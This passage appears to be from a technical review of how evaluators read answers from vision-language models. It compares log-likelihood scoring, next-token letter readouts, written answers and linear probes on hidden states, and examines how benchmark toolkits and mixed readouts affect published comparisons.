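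| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.70, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.39, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.71 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.74 |

Log-likelihoods are far closer to human judgments than written ratings are for LLaVA-1.5, but written ratings are closer for InternVL3 8B. Jang and colleagues suggest that the weaker models had trouble following the rating instructions. The results also bear on the dispute about grammar, since the log-likelihoods of single sentences followed people's ratings quite well without a paired sentence for comparison. Averaging over tokens removes much of the effect of length, and badly translated sentences are easier to spot than a misplaced adverb.

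In every model, the written ratings correlated less with the log-likelihoods when a relevant picture was present, and less still when the picture was irrelevant. Jang and colleagues interpret this as a wider gap between the models' internal representations and what they write. But for InternVL3 8B, the correlation fell by only 0.01 with a relevant picture.

The prompts could also explain part of the drop. Before rating a sentence, the models answered a question about the picture, and that question and answer stayed in the prompt. The researchers describe the log-likelihood test as using only the picture and the sentence. Including the same question and answer in both tests would show how much of the drop comes from the picture itself.

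A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's but be distributed differently. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's when there was no picture, but they clustered at the top and bottom of the scale. InternVL3 8B mostly gave ratings near 2 and 3. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's distribution was closest to the human one, although its correlation was lower than either of the others'. Pictures barely changed people's average ratings but moved the ratings of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL 7B towards the middle.

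### When the scoring model decides who looks more varied

Researchers can also use one model's log-likelihoods to compare texts by people with texts by other models. In *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025) did this for 5,000 photographs, each with five captions by different people and five by different multimodal models. They calculated the average surprisal per word of each caption, then measured how much it varied within each group of five.

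The result depended on which language model supplied the probabilities. The simplest was a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, and which the researchers trained on captions by both people and models. GPT-2 is a general language model from 2019. With the models' captions written by greedy decoding, the average variances were:

| Scoring model | Human captions | Model captions |
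|---|---|---|
| Bigram model trained on captions | 5.20 | 2.17 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.57 | 2.02 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.44 | 1.95 |

People look more than twice as varied as models in the first row and less varied in the others. Ilinykh and Dobnik attribute the reversal to the scorers' training data. A scorer trained on captions is sensitive to small departures from the usual caption style, while GPT-2 learned from general English, and the models' long descriptions may fit general English in more varied ways. They recommend reporting results from several scorers.

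Caption length may also partly explain the first row. Human captions averaged about 10 words, while the models' averaged 39, and an average over more words varies less. If the surprisals of individual words were independent and equally variable in both groups, the difference in length alone would make the human variance almost four times as large. Comparing captions of the same length would help show how much of the difference comes from length rather than variety.

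### Conflicts between a picture and a text

A model may be given a photograph of a blue sky with a passage that calls the sky grey. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses 2,765 such conflicts to test whether models combine evidence the way people combine sight with touch or sound. In many perception experiments, people give a sense more weight when it is more reliable.

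Barua and colleagues measured preference as the difference between the length-averaged log-likelihoods of the two answers. A positive score favours the answer in the passage. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages, and fitted a simple rule to the scores:

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the model's preference when it sees only the question, and *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> are the changes in preference from adding only the passage or only the picture. The β values are the weights of the two sources. Suppose that π<sub>0</sub> is 0.2, *e*<sub>T</sub> is 3.0 and *e*<sub>V</sub> is −2.5. If both weights are 1, the score is 0.7, which favors the passage. If the passage's weight is 0.6 and the picture's is still 1, the score is −0.5, which favors the picture.

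The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' scores and 69% in Gemma 3's, on combinations of blur and word noise that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. In Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, the picture had more weight than the passage, but the scores often favored the passage anyway because it supplied stronger evidence. The rule's form resembles theories of human perception, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would resolve these conflicts in the same way.

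Every term in the rule also comes from the same log-likelihood readout, so a good fit shows that the scores are systematically related to one another, but not that they predict what a model would write. Barua and colleagues therefore checked the scores against written answers. They listed the two answers as lettered options, let each model reason, and repeated every question with the letters swapped.

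The model chose the same answer before and after the swap in 75% to 80% of the pairs. Among those pairs, its choice agreed with the log-likelihood score 75% to 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement was 82% to 94% for the third of pairs with the largest scores, but only 63% to 69% for the third with the smallest. Across all pairs, including those where the choice was not stable, the model made a stable choice that agreed with the score in about 59% to 65% of cases.

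The researchers consider the score an acceptable substitute for the written answer, particularly when the score is large. That seems reasonable for averages over many conflicts, but the score is a poor guide to individual close cases. The test with lettered options also doesn't show what a model would write if the prompt didn't list the two answers.

Gemma 3 needed an additional correction. It tended to write "No" with a capital letter, so the lowercase candidate "no" had a probability near zero. At the first token where the two candidates differed, starting the reply with "The answer is" raised their median combined probability from about three in a hundred million to 60%. Without that opening, the score could have reflected how Gemma begins a sentence as much as which source it followed.

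### Which human response each readout resembles

People's responses also depend on how researchers collect them. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that different ways of asking the same question can produce qualitatively different patterns in people, and use the term "linking function" for the rule that connects a model's internal values to a human response. A readout is such a rule. The closest matches are roughly these:

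| Human response | Closest readout | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time for a word | Log probability of that word in context | None of the readouts produces an actual reading time |
| Looking at one of two pictures after hearing a word | Log-likelihood of the word with each picture | Looking also reflects interest and habit |
| Pointing to one of several pictures | One choice among all the pictures in the same prompt | Scoring each picture separately prevents direct comparison |
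| Choosing the better of two sentences | Next-token readout of "1" or "2", with both sentences shown | A minimal-pair log-likelihood compares the sentences without asking |
| Accepting or rejecting one sentence | Next-token readout or written answer to the same question | The model may lean towards "yes" |
| Rating a sentence | Written rating, or an average weighted by the probabilities of the ratings | People see earlier items and can adjust their use of the scale |

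Log-likelihoods correspond most clearly to human reading, where researchers use surprisal to estimate how much effort a word takes to process. To judge a sentence, a person must also understand the question and decide what counts as acceptable. A log-likelihood readout skips those steps, which helps small models that follow instructions poorly but leaves out part of the human judgment.

Looking tasks are an intermediate case. For the generative models in DevBench, the next-token readout, which uses an explicit yes-or-no question, was usually more accurate than the log-likelihood of the word. This was so even though log-likelihood seems the more natural comparison, since the child doesn't have to answer a question. Similarity between the tasks is a reason to choose a readout in advance, but it doesn't guarantee a closer match with the data.

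Evaluators can avoid choosing a single counterpart by giving people and models several tasks. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, had ChatGPT rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale and choose the more grammatical of two. They compared its answers with existing human judgments on 148 grammatical phenomena. An evaluator can then check whether a model's answers resemble people's and whether they change similarly from task to task.

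An average can also hide two groups of people who judge sentences differently. In the grammaticality data, some participants rejected sentences that used "themselves" for one person, and others accepted all of them. If the two groups are the same size, half of the judgments are "correct". A model that accepts such a sentence in half of its runs has the same average, but it doesn't answer like either group. Detecting the difference requires repeated judgments from the same people, which Dentella and colleagues collected and most of the other studies did not.

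## Evidence from hidden states: is the answer there when the readout misses it?

A readout can miss an answer that the model could have given. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy on school science questions fell from 81% to 45% when the evaluators added "Let me think step by step." to the prompt but scored the answer letters before the model had written anything. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations recovered the right answer to 79% of the questions, and the model scored 75% when it could write out its reasoning first.

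Results like these help distinguish a failed readout from missing knowledge. But the classifier was trained on labelled answers, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from an answer the model had already computed.

### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the correct option, from these hidden states, while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe gives each option *a* a score by multiplying the hidden state *h* by a list of weights *w*<sub>a</sub>, and picks the option with the highest score:

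$$\text{score}_a=w_a\cdot h$$

The model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed list of weights for that token. A next-token readout of the letters "A" and "B" is therefore a linear function of the hidden state, just like a linear probe on that state. The probe only replaces the model's weights for the letters with weights fitted to labelled examples.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's success shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. A probe may also learn the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe predicted words' real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the arbitrary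 labels with 71.2%. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe could learn most of the arbitrary labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the model.

### Asking for reasoning but scoring a letter

Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on all 4,241 test questions in ScienceQA. The questions have two to five lettered options, and 2,017 of them come with a picture. The results in per cent were:

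| Readout | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, "Let me think step by step." | First option chosen, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, scored immediately | 80.76 | 45.48 | 94.08 |
| Linear probe on the same hidden state | 84.27 | 78.94 | 35.96 |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | Not applicable | 75.24 | 42.09 |
| Option texts, length-averaged log-likelihood | 52.32 | 55.41 | Not reported |

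The written answers would score even higher with a better parser. The evaluators counted 215 replies as wrong because they couldn't extract a choice from them, but about 79% of the other replies were right.

To check whether the model was responding to the first option's content, Li and colleagues shuffled the options five times and relabelled them so that the first was always "A". With the instruction, the model still chose the first option 93.5% of the time, and its accuracy was 45.8%. Always answering "A" would have scored 40.0%, because about half of the questions have only two options. The letter scores therefore contained very little information about the right answer. Because "A" was always first, this test can't distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

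Four requests to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 28 to 35 points, while ending the prompt with "Reasoning:" lowered it by only 3.6. Li and colleagues conclude that the drop depends on how strongly the prompt's ending encourages a long reply.

On the questions with pictures, they also found that the instruction made the answer letters about fourteen times less probable in total and made words that might begin an explanation, such as "First" and "Let", four times more probable. But this shift can't be the whole cause, because even without the instruction the letters had a combined probability of only about two in a hundred million, and the readout was still 83% accurate on those questions. The model may have been about to write the letter in another form, for example after a space.

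The letters' ranking must also have changed, because the readout compares only the letters. In a sample of 200 questions, the correct letter kept about the same probability when it was "A" but lost much of it when it was another letter.

When the option texts were scored, the instruction raised accuracy by three points instead of lowering it. This suggests that the instruction mainly disrupts short answer labels, but it is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge, because accuracy was poor with both prompts. Without the instruction, accuracy was 28 points lower when scoring texts than when scoring letters, which is similar to the drops on BloomBench.

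### What the probe might add of its own

Li and colleagues conclude that the answer usually remains in the hidden states despite the instruction, and that the immediate readout misses it. The probe, which is central to this claim, has only 17,920 weights, but they were trained on ScienceQA's own training questions.

The probe's accuracy depended on having the hidden state from the right question, so the probe had not simply learned which letters are usually right. When the researchers shuffled the hidden states among the questions in a separate check, its accuracy fell from 86.25% to 33.75%, about what random choice would give.

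A harder problem is that a hidden state could represent the question and its options without containing an answer, and the probe could have learned to find the answer from them. Li and colleagues compare how much the probe added to the letter readout with each prompt:

$$\Gamma=(78.94-45.48)-(84.27-80.76)=33.46-3.51=29.95$$

They take a large Γ as a sign that the probe recovers something specific to the prompt with the instruction. However, a probe that solved about 80% of the questions by itself would produce the same pattern, because it would add little to a readout that is already 81% accurate and much to one that is 45% accurate.

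The layer-by-layer results are more helpful. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on each layer, using 400 questions. With both prompts, accuracy stayed near chance through the early and middle layers and rose sharply in the late ones. This fits a model that works out the answer in its late layers, but it is not conclusive, because the last position in the prompt may also contain little information about the question until then.

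The researchers also retrained the output layer alone, which turns hidden states into logits, on 3,000 examples. Accuracy with the instruction rose from 45.48% to 70.90%, and without it barely changed, at 80.60%. This confirms that a different output layer can recover many of the answers from the same hidden states. But retraining relies on labelled examples, so it has the same weakness as the probe.

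Letting the model write is the control that best answers the objection, because it involves no training on the questions. The model scored 75.24% with the instruction still in the prompt, so the instruction clearly didn't destroy its ability to answer. This doesn't prove that the answer was already in the hidden state before the first word, since the model does more computation as it writes. The evidence for that narrower claim comes from the probe and the layer results, which make it likely but not certain.

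A further test could use the questions the model gets wrong without the instruction. If a probe trained on correct answers often chose the same wrong options as the model, it would probably be picking up the model's answer. If it got those questions right, it would more likely be adding something from the probe's training.

### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Li and colleagues repeated the letter readout on other benchmarks and models:

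| Benchmark | Model | No instruction | With instruction | Change | First option chosen, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.48 | 28.47 | −54.02 | 94.66 |
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 79.02 | 46.73 | −32.29 | 66.71 |
| MMMU, ten subjects | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.90 | 31.82 | −16.08 | Not reported |
| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 93.31 | 99.11 | +5.80 | Not reported |
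| ScienceQA, with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 80.07 | 58.11 | −21.96 | 65.10 |
| ScienceQA, with pictures | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 66.14 | 63.06 | −3.07 | 46.80 |

The gain on MMBench is hard to interpret without the first-option rate. If the correct option usually came first in the version used, a stronger lean towards the first option would raise accuracy and might explain a score as high as 99%. LLaVA-1.5 lost only three points and chose the first option much less often than the Qwen models, so the instruction doesn't produce the same lean in every model.

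The number of options may also matter. On ScienceQA questions with pictures, the smaller Qwen model lost 26.9 points when there were two options and 14.2 when there were four. But the larger model fell to 28% on AI2D, where questions have four options, so more options don't reliably limit the loss.

The researchers fitted no probes in these additional tests. So the evidence that the answer remains in the hidden state comes from one model on one benchmark, even though the drop in accuracy is more widespread.

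### When correcting the logits is enough

An evaluator may not need hidden states to recover a missing answer. If the instruction only adds a bias to the logit of "A", subtracting that bias would recover the answer. Li and colleagues don't report such a correction.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how much a correction of this kind can help. They asked text-only models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions and scored 50%, because the correct answer to half of them was "NO". But its score for "YES" usually exceeded its score for "NO" by more when the conclusion was valid. This margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, where 0.5 would mean no separation. A linear probe reached 0.964.

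The margins were in roughly the right order, but all were above zero. Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the cut-off between the two answers, choosing it on some types of argument and testing it on others, which raised accuracy to 81.0%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81.4%, mainly by moving the margins back towards zero.

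They use this comparison to distinguish three possibilities:

| Logit margin | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | The cut-off is in the wrong place |
| Near chance | Separates right from wrong | The information is present, but the answer logits don't reflect it |
| Near chance | Near chance | The probe finds no answer to recover |

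For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin, so access to the hidden states added very little. But moving the cut-off doesn't always work. When the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, some larger models' margins pointed in the wrong direction, which no cut-off can fix. Li and colleagues' readout also used letters, so only a test would show whether a correction for "A" would be enough.

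As a control, Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on the conclusion alone, without the premises. It still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of the full probe's success could have come from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A similar control would suit the ScienceQA probe, with the question removed and the options kept.

### Other gaps between hidden states and answers

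Several studies have found that probes on multimodal models are more accurate than the models' own answers. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, asked Qwen2.5-VL 32B yes-or-no questions about pictures and documents, such as whether a box on a page contained a title. Accuracy in per cent, before and after they trained all the layers of the language model on the same kind of question, was:

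| Task | Answers, before | Probe, before | Answers, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 67.96 | 92.78 | 92.29 | 96.60 |
| Words in an image | 54.43 | 79.84 | 68.06 | 84.39 |
| Parts of a document | 66.50 | 92.89 | 83.42 | 92.94 |
| Charts | 63.34 | 70.48 | 66.54 | 72.15 |

The first two columns compare a probe trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task with a model that had no such training, so the large gap between them may overstate the model's hidden knowledge. Once the model had also trained on the task, the gap fell from 24.8 points to 4.3 for colours and shapes, and from 26.4 to 9.5 for parts of a document. The remaining gaps are better evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's answers.

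The prompt may also have lowered the original scores, because the model had to write "1" for yes and "0" for no. Kawasaki and colleagues used only questions that a smaller Qwen model had got wrong, so the scores don't represent performance on ordinary document questions.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, blacked out objects in photographs and asked whether those objects were there. They trained their probes on the original photographs and tested them on the altered ones, so the probes couldn't learn to associate a black patch with "no". Probes on the last layer were 94.92% accurate, while answers read from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were 80.79% accurate.

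They attributed the gap to the output layer and retrained only that layer in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Accuracy on photographs with the object blacked out rose from 49.0% to 84.2%, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 95.4% to about 82%, judging by the published scores. Part of the gain therefore came from the model answering "Yes" less often, which a different cut-off might also have achieved. Overall accuracy still rose by about 11 points.

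A probe can also succeed without any information from the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B whether one object was above or below another. A probe predicted the right answer 94% of the time, while the model scored 59%. Strengthening the activations linked to this direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%. This gain isn't evidence of hidden visual knowledge, because the model was relying on a habit of answering "above". When the researchers replaced the picture with a grey rectangle, the model still scored 60%, and the same intervention raised its accuracy by almost as much.

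This control shows that the model's answers didn't depend on the picture. To test whether a probe's predictions depend on it, researchers need to run the probe without the picture. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) did this for questions about where objects are. On questions that seven models had answered wrongly, the probes identified the true relation 99.8% of the time with the picture and 13.7% with a blank image (chance is 25%). That is much stronger evidence that visual information was present but missing from the answer.

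Moving hidden states along a direction found by a probe can test whether that direction affects the answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), this made four models better at counting objects, while random directions made them worse. The direction can therefore influence the answer. But the researchers used the correct count to choose the direction, so the intervention may have supplied that count instead of uncovering one the model already had.

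### Scoring the token that the prompt asks for

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that evaluators should score the token the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for reasoning, they should let the model write it and then score the answer that follows. To score a letter immediately, they should end the prompt with something that calls for a letter, such as "Answer:", which worked well with immediate scoring. Written answers were between 77% and 87% accurate across the eleven prompt endings tested.

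In Verma's text-only test, Qwen3-14B scored 21% when the evaluator read letters at the wrong position, which may be another case of this mismatch. But following the rule doesn't guarantee a good readout. The smallest model Zeng and colleagues tested did no better than guessing with lettered options, even though the prompt listed the letters they scored.

An evaluator can look for a mismatch by generating a few replies and checking whether the answer appears at the position the readout scores. If the model starts with an explanation instead, the evaluator needs to check the letter scores at that position against the written answers. Another clear warning is a model choosing the first option more than 90% of the time, especially if it still does so after the options are reordered.

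Letting the model reason can also change the answer. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested three multimodal models on questions about spatial relations. A probe at the point where a direct answer would begin was 99% correct on one set of questions. It did better than both the models' direct answers and their answers after a short explanation. An evaluator who switches to written reasoning is therefore also testing whether the model keeps a correct answer while it explains itself.

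## How published evaluations read answers, and what a fair comparison requires

The common tools for testing multimodal models now have each model write an answer, then extract its choice from the text. Some benchmarks instead score the option texts by log-likelihood, and some use different methods for different models. In a 2026 results table for a mathematics test, the best open model, scored by log-likelihood, is 1.5 points behind the best commercial model, scored on its written answers. Because the scoring methods differ, the gap is weak evidence about how the models' mathematical knowledge compares.

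### SEED-Bench and MMBench

In 2023, many multimodal models couldn't reliably answer a multiple-choice question with just a letter. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) let every model write freely, then extracted its choice from the reply. Simple rules first look for an option letter. If they find none, a language model receives the question, the options and the reply, and returns the option that the reply matches, or "Z" if none fits.

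Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *SEED-Bench*, a benchmark of 19,242 four-option questions about pictures and videos. They compared the log-likelihoods of the option texts instead of reading written replies, so a model didn't have to produce a letter and the order of the options couldn't affect the result. They also objected that ChatGPT, which MMBench used at the time to identify the intended choice, agreed with people only 87.0% of the time.

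A 2024 revision of MMBench replaced ChatGPT with GPT-4, which agreed with volunteers on 91.5% of about 420 replies. Those were all replies that the rules had failed to parse, so the error rate across all replies must be much lower. If GPT-4 misread 8.5% of the unparsed replies from every model, the effect would be as follows (all figures in per cent):

| Model | Replies the rules could parse | Accuracy, rules only | Accuracy, rules and GPT-4 | Replies GPT-4 may have misread |
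|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8 | 39.9 | 63.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4V | 91.8 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 0.7 |
| MiniCPM-V | 95.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 0.2 |

Counting the unparsed replies as wrong would have distorted the scores far more than GPT-4's mistakes did. About two-thirds of VisualGLM's unparsed replies were right, a slightly higher share than among the replies the rules could parse. The parser also affected the ranking, as Gemini was just ahead of GPT-4V with the rules alone but 2.5 points behind when GPT-4 helped parse the replies.

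The 87.0% figure was therefore a weak reason to give up written answers. The other two reasons for SEED-Bench's readout are sound, but scoring option texts lets their length and the language prior affect the choice. Li and colleagues also tested three language models, Vicuna, LLaMA and Flan-T5, without the pictures. These scored between 26.8% and 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So the prior alone rarely points to the right answer, partly because the researchers had removed every question that Vicuna, LLaMA and a larger version of Flan-T5 all got right without the picture. The prior could still bias a multimodal model towards a wrong option.

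### What the tools do by default

VLMEvalKit, a widely used toolkit that includes MMBench's evaluation code, reads written answers from every model on every benchmark. *VLMEvalKit* (2024) justifies this as closer to real use. Its SEED-Bench scores therefore come from a different readout than those in the original SEED-Bench paper. As of June 2026, VLMEvalKit's *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models* warned users about this difference and named SEED-Bench as an example.

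Two laboratories can also run the same VLMEvalKit command and have their models' answers read in different ways. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, a language model extracts the answers if the evaluator has supplied an API key. Without a key, the program searches the reply for strings such as "Yes" or "A". If a model comes with its own prompt, that prompt replaces the benchmark's.

The defaults also change over time. In August 2025, the developers began sending more replies to the language model for extraction, which slightly raised multiple-choice scores. In September, they added an option that separates a model's reasoning from its answer before parsing. They strongly recommend it for reasoning models, but it is off by default.

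Another toolkit for multimodal models, lmms-eval, also uses written answers by default, but its *Task Configuration* lists log-likelihood scoring as an alternative that task creators can select. In lm-evaluation-harness, a similar tool mainly for text models, setting names can be misleading. Its *Concepts & Architecture* describes a "multiple_choice" setting that computes the log probability of each answer choice, so the model never writes an answer. Readers therefore can't tell which readout a paper used from the phrase "multiple-choice accuracy" alone.

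EvalScope, another tool, can run a benchmark with its own code or with VLMEvalKit's. Its *VLMEvalKit* page warns that the two differ in prompts, extraction rules and judging, and advises users to use only one within a comparison.

Such differences can be large. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published. The company tested the model with three implementations of MMLU. The original code, which compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, gave about 64%. So did the version from HELM, a Stanford project, which took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The leaderboard's version, which scored each letter together with the full text of its option, gave about 49%. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole 15-point gap.

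### Access to token probabilities

Evaluators often can't apply a probability-based readout to commercial models. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) gave language models the text of 709 fables and asked them to choose the moral of each from five options. They reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and could get the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o, but none for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Other interfaces may have offered more. R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can compute its probabilities.

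In 2026, Raimondi and colleagues reported that the public interfaces they used gave no token probabilities for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies can change this access at any time, and it may differ between their models. An evaluation should therefore record the model version, the interface and the date.

The top 20 token probabilities are usually enough for comparing answer letters. In the MORABLES tests, the letters were consistently among GPT-4o's top 20 tokens. If an answer token is missing from the list, at least 20 other tokens are at least as probable, so its probability can't exceed 1/21, or about 4.8%. The evaluator then knows the minimum margin between that answer and a listed one, but not the exact margin.

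Log-likelihood scoring requires more access, because the evaluator chooses the text to score. An interface that reports probabilities only for what the model writes can't score "a Pembroke Welsh corgi" unless the model writes it. If the interface lets the evaluator supply the start of a reply, they could submit "a" and look up the probability of "Pembroke", then submit "a Pembroke" and look up "Welsh". The total would still be incomplete if any word fell outside the top 20.

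### Models that reason first

A model that reasons before it answers has no simple likelihood readout, even if all its probabilities are available. Its answer depends on the reasoning that it happens to write. For a question *q* (with its picture), the probability of an answer *a* is an average over every possible piece of reasoning *r*:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)$$

There are far too many possible pieces of reasoning to add up. Suppose 80% of them lead towards option A and give it a probability of 99%, while the other 20% lead elsewhere and give it 2%. The overall probability of A is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 79.6%. An evaluator who scores the letters after a single piece of reasoning will get either 99% or 2%. If they score the letters straight after the question, they measure a way of answering that the model doesn't normally use.

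The evaluator can instead have the model reason through the question many times, then either count its answers or average the letter probabilities at the end of each run. With 100 runs in this example, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for counting and 3.9 for averaging. Averaging is barely more precise because the reasoning has nearly determined the answer before the model writes the letter.

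### Different readouts in one table

The mathematics table mentioned at the start comes from CompMath-MCQ, the set of 1,500 university questions. Raimondi and colleagues used log-likelihood for the open models and written answers for the commercial ones:

| Model | Readout | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | Option texts, length-averaged log-likelihood | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct | Option texts, length-averaged log-likelihood | 89.4 |
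| Gemini 3 Flash | Written number of an option | 86.5 |
| GPT-5 | Written number of an option | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written number of an option | 90.9 |

They conclude that specialised open models are rapidly closing the gap with commercial ones. That may well be true, but the comparison could be biased in either direction. The commercial models saw all three options together, which can greatly help a strong model. But they also had to put a number inside a specified tag, and the researchers counted any other format as wrong, which may have lowered the models' scores.

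The 1.5-point gap also amounts to only about 22 questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 1.1 points, so the order of the top models would be uncertain even if their answers were read the same way. The researchers could have made the comparison much cleaner by also giving the five open models the commercial models' prompt, since all five can write a number.

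A multimodal results table may also mix different ways of reading answers. *SEED-Bench-2-Plus* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 open and three commercial models on roughly 2,300 questions about charts, maps and websites. It describes its method as choosing the option with the highest likelihood. GPT-4V came first with 53.8%, and the open model InternLM-XComposer2 came third with 51.5%. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained likelihoods for the commercial models. It reports Gemini's results only for tasks in which the model responded to more than half of the items, which suggests that at least Gemini wrote its answers.

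Marcuzzo and colleagues scored every model the same way, by the first token of its written answer. They compared this with choosing the most probable letter, using 100 fables and allowing some randomness in the models' choices. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% with the written token and 71.0% with the most probable letter, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5% respectively. The researchers consider the two methods equally valid.

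The two readouts that agreed are closely related, and would have given identical answers without the added randomness. Their agreement is no evidence that scoring the texts of the morals would agree with either.

### Starting from the claim

To choose a readout, an evaluator first has to decide what the score is meant to show.

| Claim | Suitable readout | What the evaluator has to watch |
|---|---|---|
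| The model has the knowledge needed to answer | At least two readouts with different demands | Failure with every readout still isn't proof that the knowledge is missing |
| People who ask the model will get right answers | A written answer to a realistic prompt | Refusals and unreadable replies count as failures |
| The model's choices resemble people's | The closest match to the task people did, with a graded score | Resemblance may only reflect accuracy |

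When judging what a model knows, one well-controlled success can outweigh a failure with another readout, but reporting only the best of several readouts overstates the result. One way to avoid this is to choose the readout using half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

Researchers have less choice in how they read answers when they make claims about usable ability. If a model gives the user an unrelated explanation, the user hasn't received the answer, even if the correct answer has a high log-likelihood score.

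Claims about a model also have to be limited to what the answer options can test. A multiple-choice score shows that a model ranks the right option above the wrong ones listed. When Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the right moral with "None of the other options", GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 30.1%. Its high score on the original questions therefore didn't show that it could detect when none of the listed morals fitted.

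### Keeping the readout the same and changing one part at a time

A comparison between models needs at least one readout that works for all of them. If the comparison includes commercial models, this readout will usually be a written answer. For the open models, the evaluator can add a log-likelihood readout and report it in a separate column.

The same readout can use different prompt strings for different models, since base and instruction-tuned models, for example, need different input formats. A reasonable rule is to keep the question, options and scoring method the same while using each model's documented format. An evaluator who improves the prompt for one model should spend the same effort on the others.

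The choice of prompt can create apparent differences in ability between models. On MORABLES, DeepSeek V3 scored 70.6% when the prompt contained one worked example and 50.4% when it contained none. Most of that drop came from replies in an invalid format. Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 73.6% to 70.4%, so its lead over DeepSeek V3 grew from 3 points to 20.

Even the option labels can affect a comparison. On a sample of 100 fables, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Llama by seven points when the options were labelled with letters and by one point when they were labelled with numbers. With so few fables, the difference could be due to chance, but the effect of labels is easy to check.

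To find out why two readouts disagree, the evaluator has to change the prompt and the scoring separately. Going straight from scoring option texts without a list to scoring letters with one changes both. A third condition separates them, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | What the evaluator scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Option texts | 60 |
| Question and lettered options | Option texts | 78 |
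| Question and lettered options | Letters | 82 |

Here, listing the options adds 18 points and scoring letters adds another four. The fourth combination, scoring letters that aren't defined in the prompt, would make no sense. In every condition, the evaluator also needs to score a token in the answer format specified in the prompt.

The *CLI Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness shows how to run one dataset in several formats, including lettered options and free-form answers, by adding a suffix to its name. Switching the format can change both the prompt and the scoring, so evaluators should inspect the actual requests before attributing a difference in results to either.

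### Rotating the options

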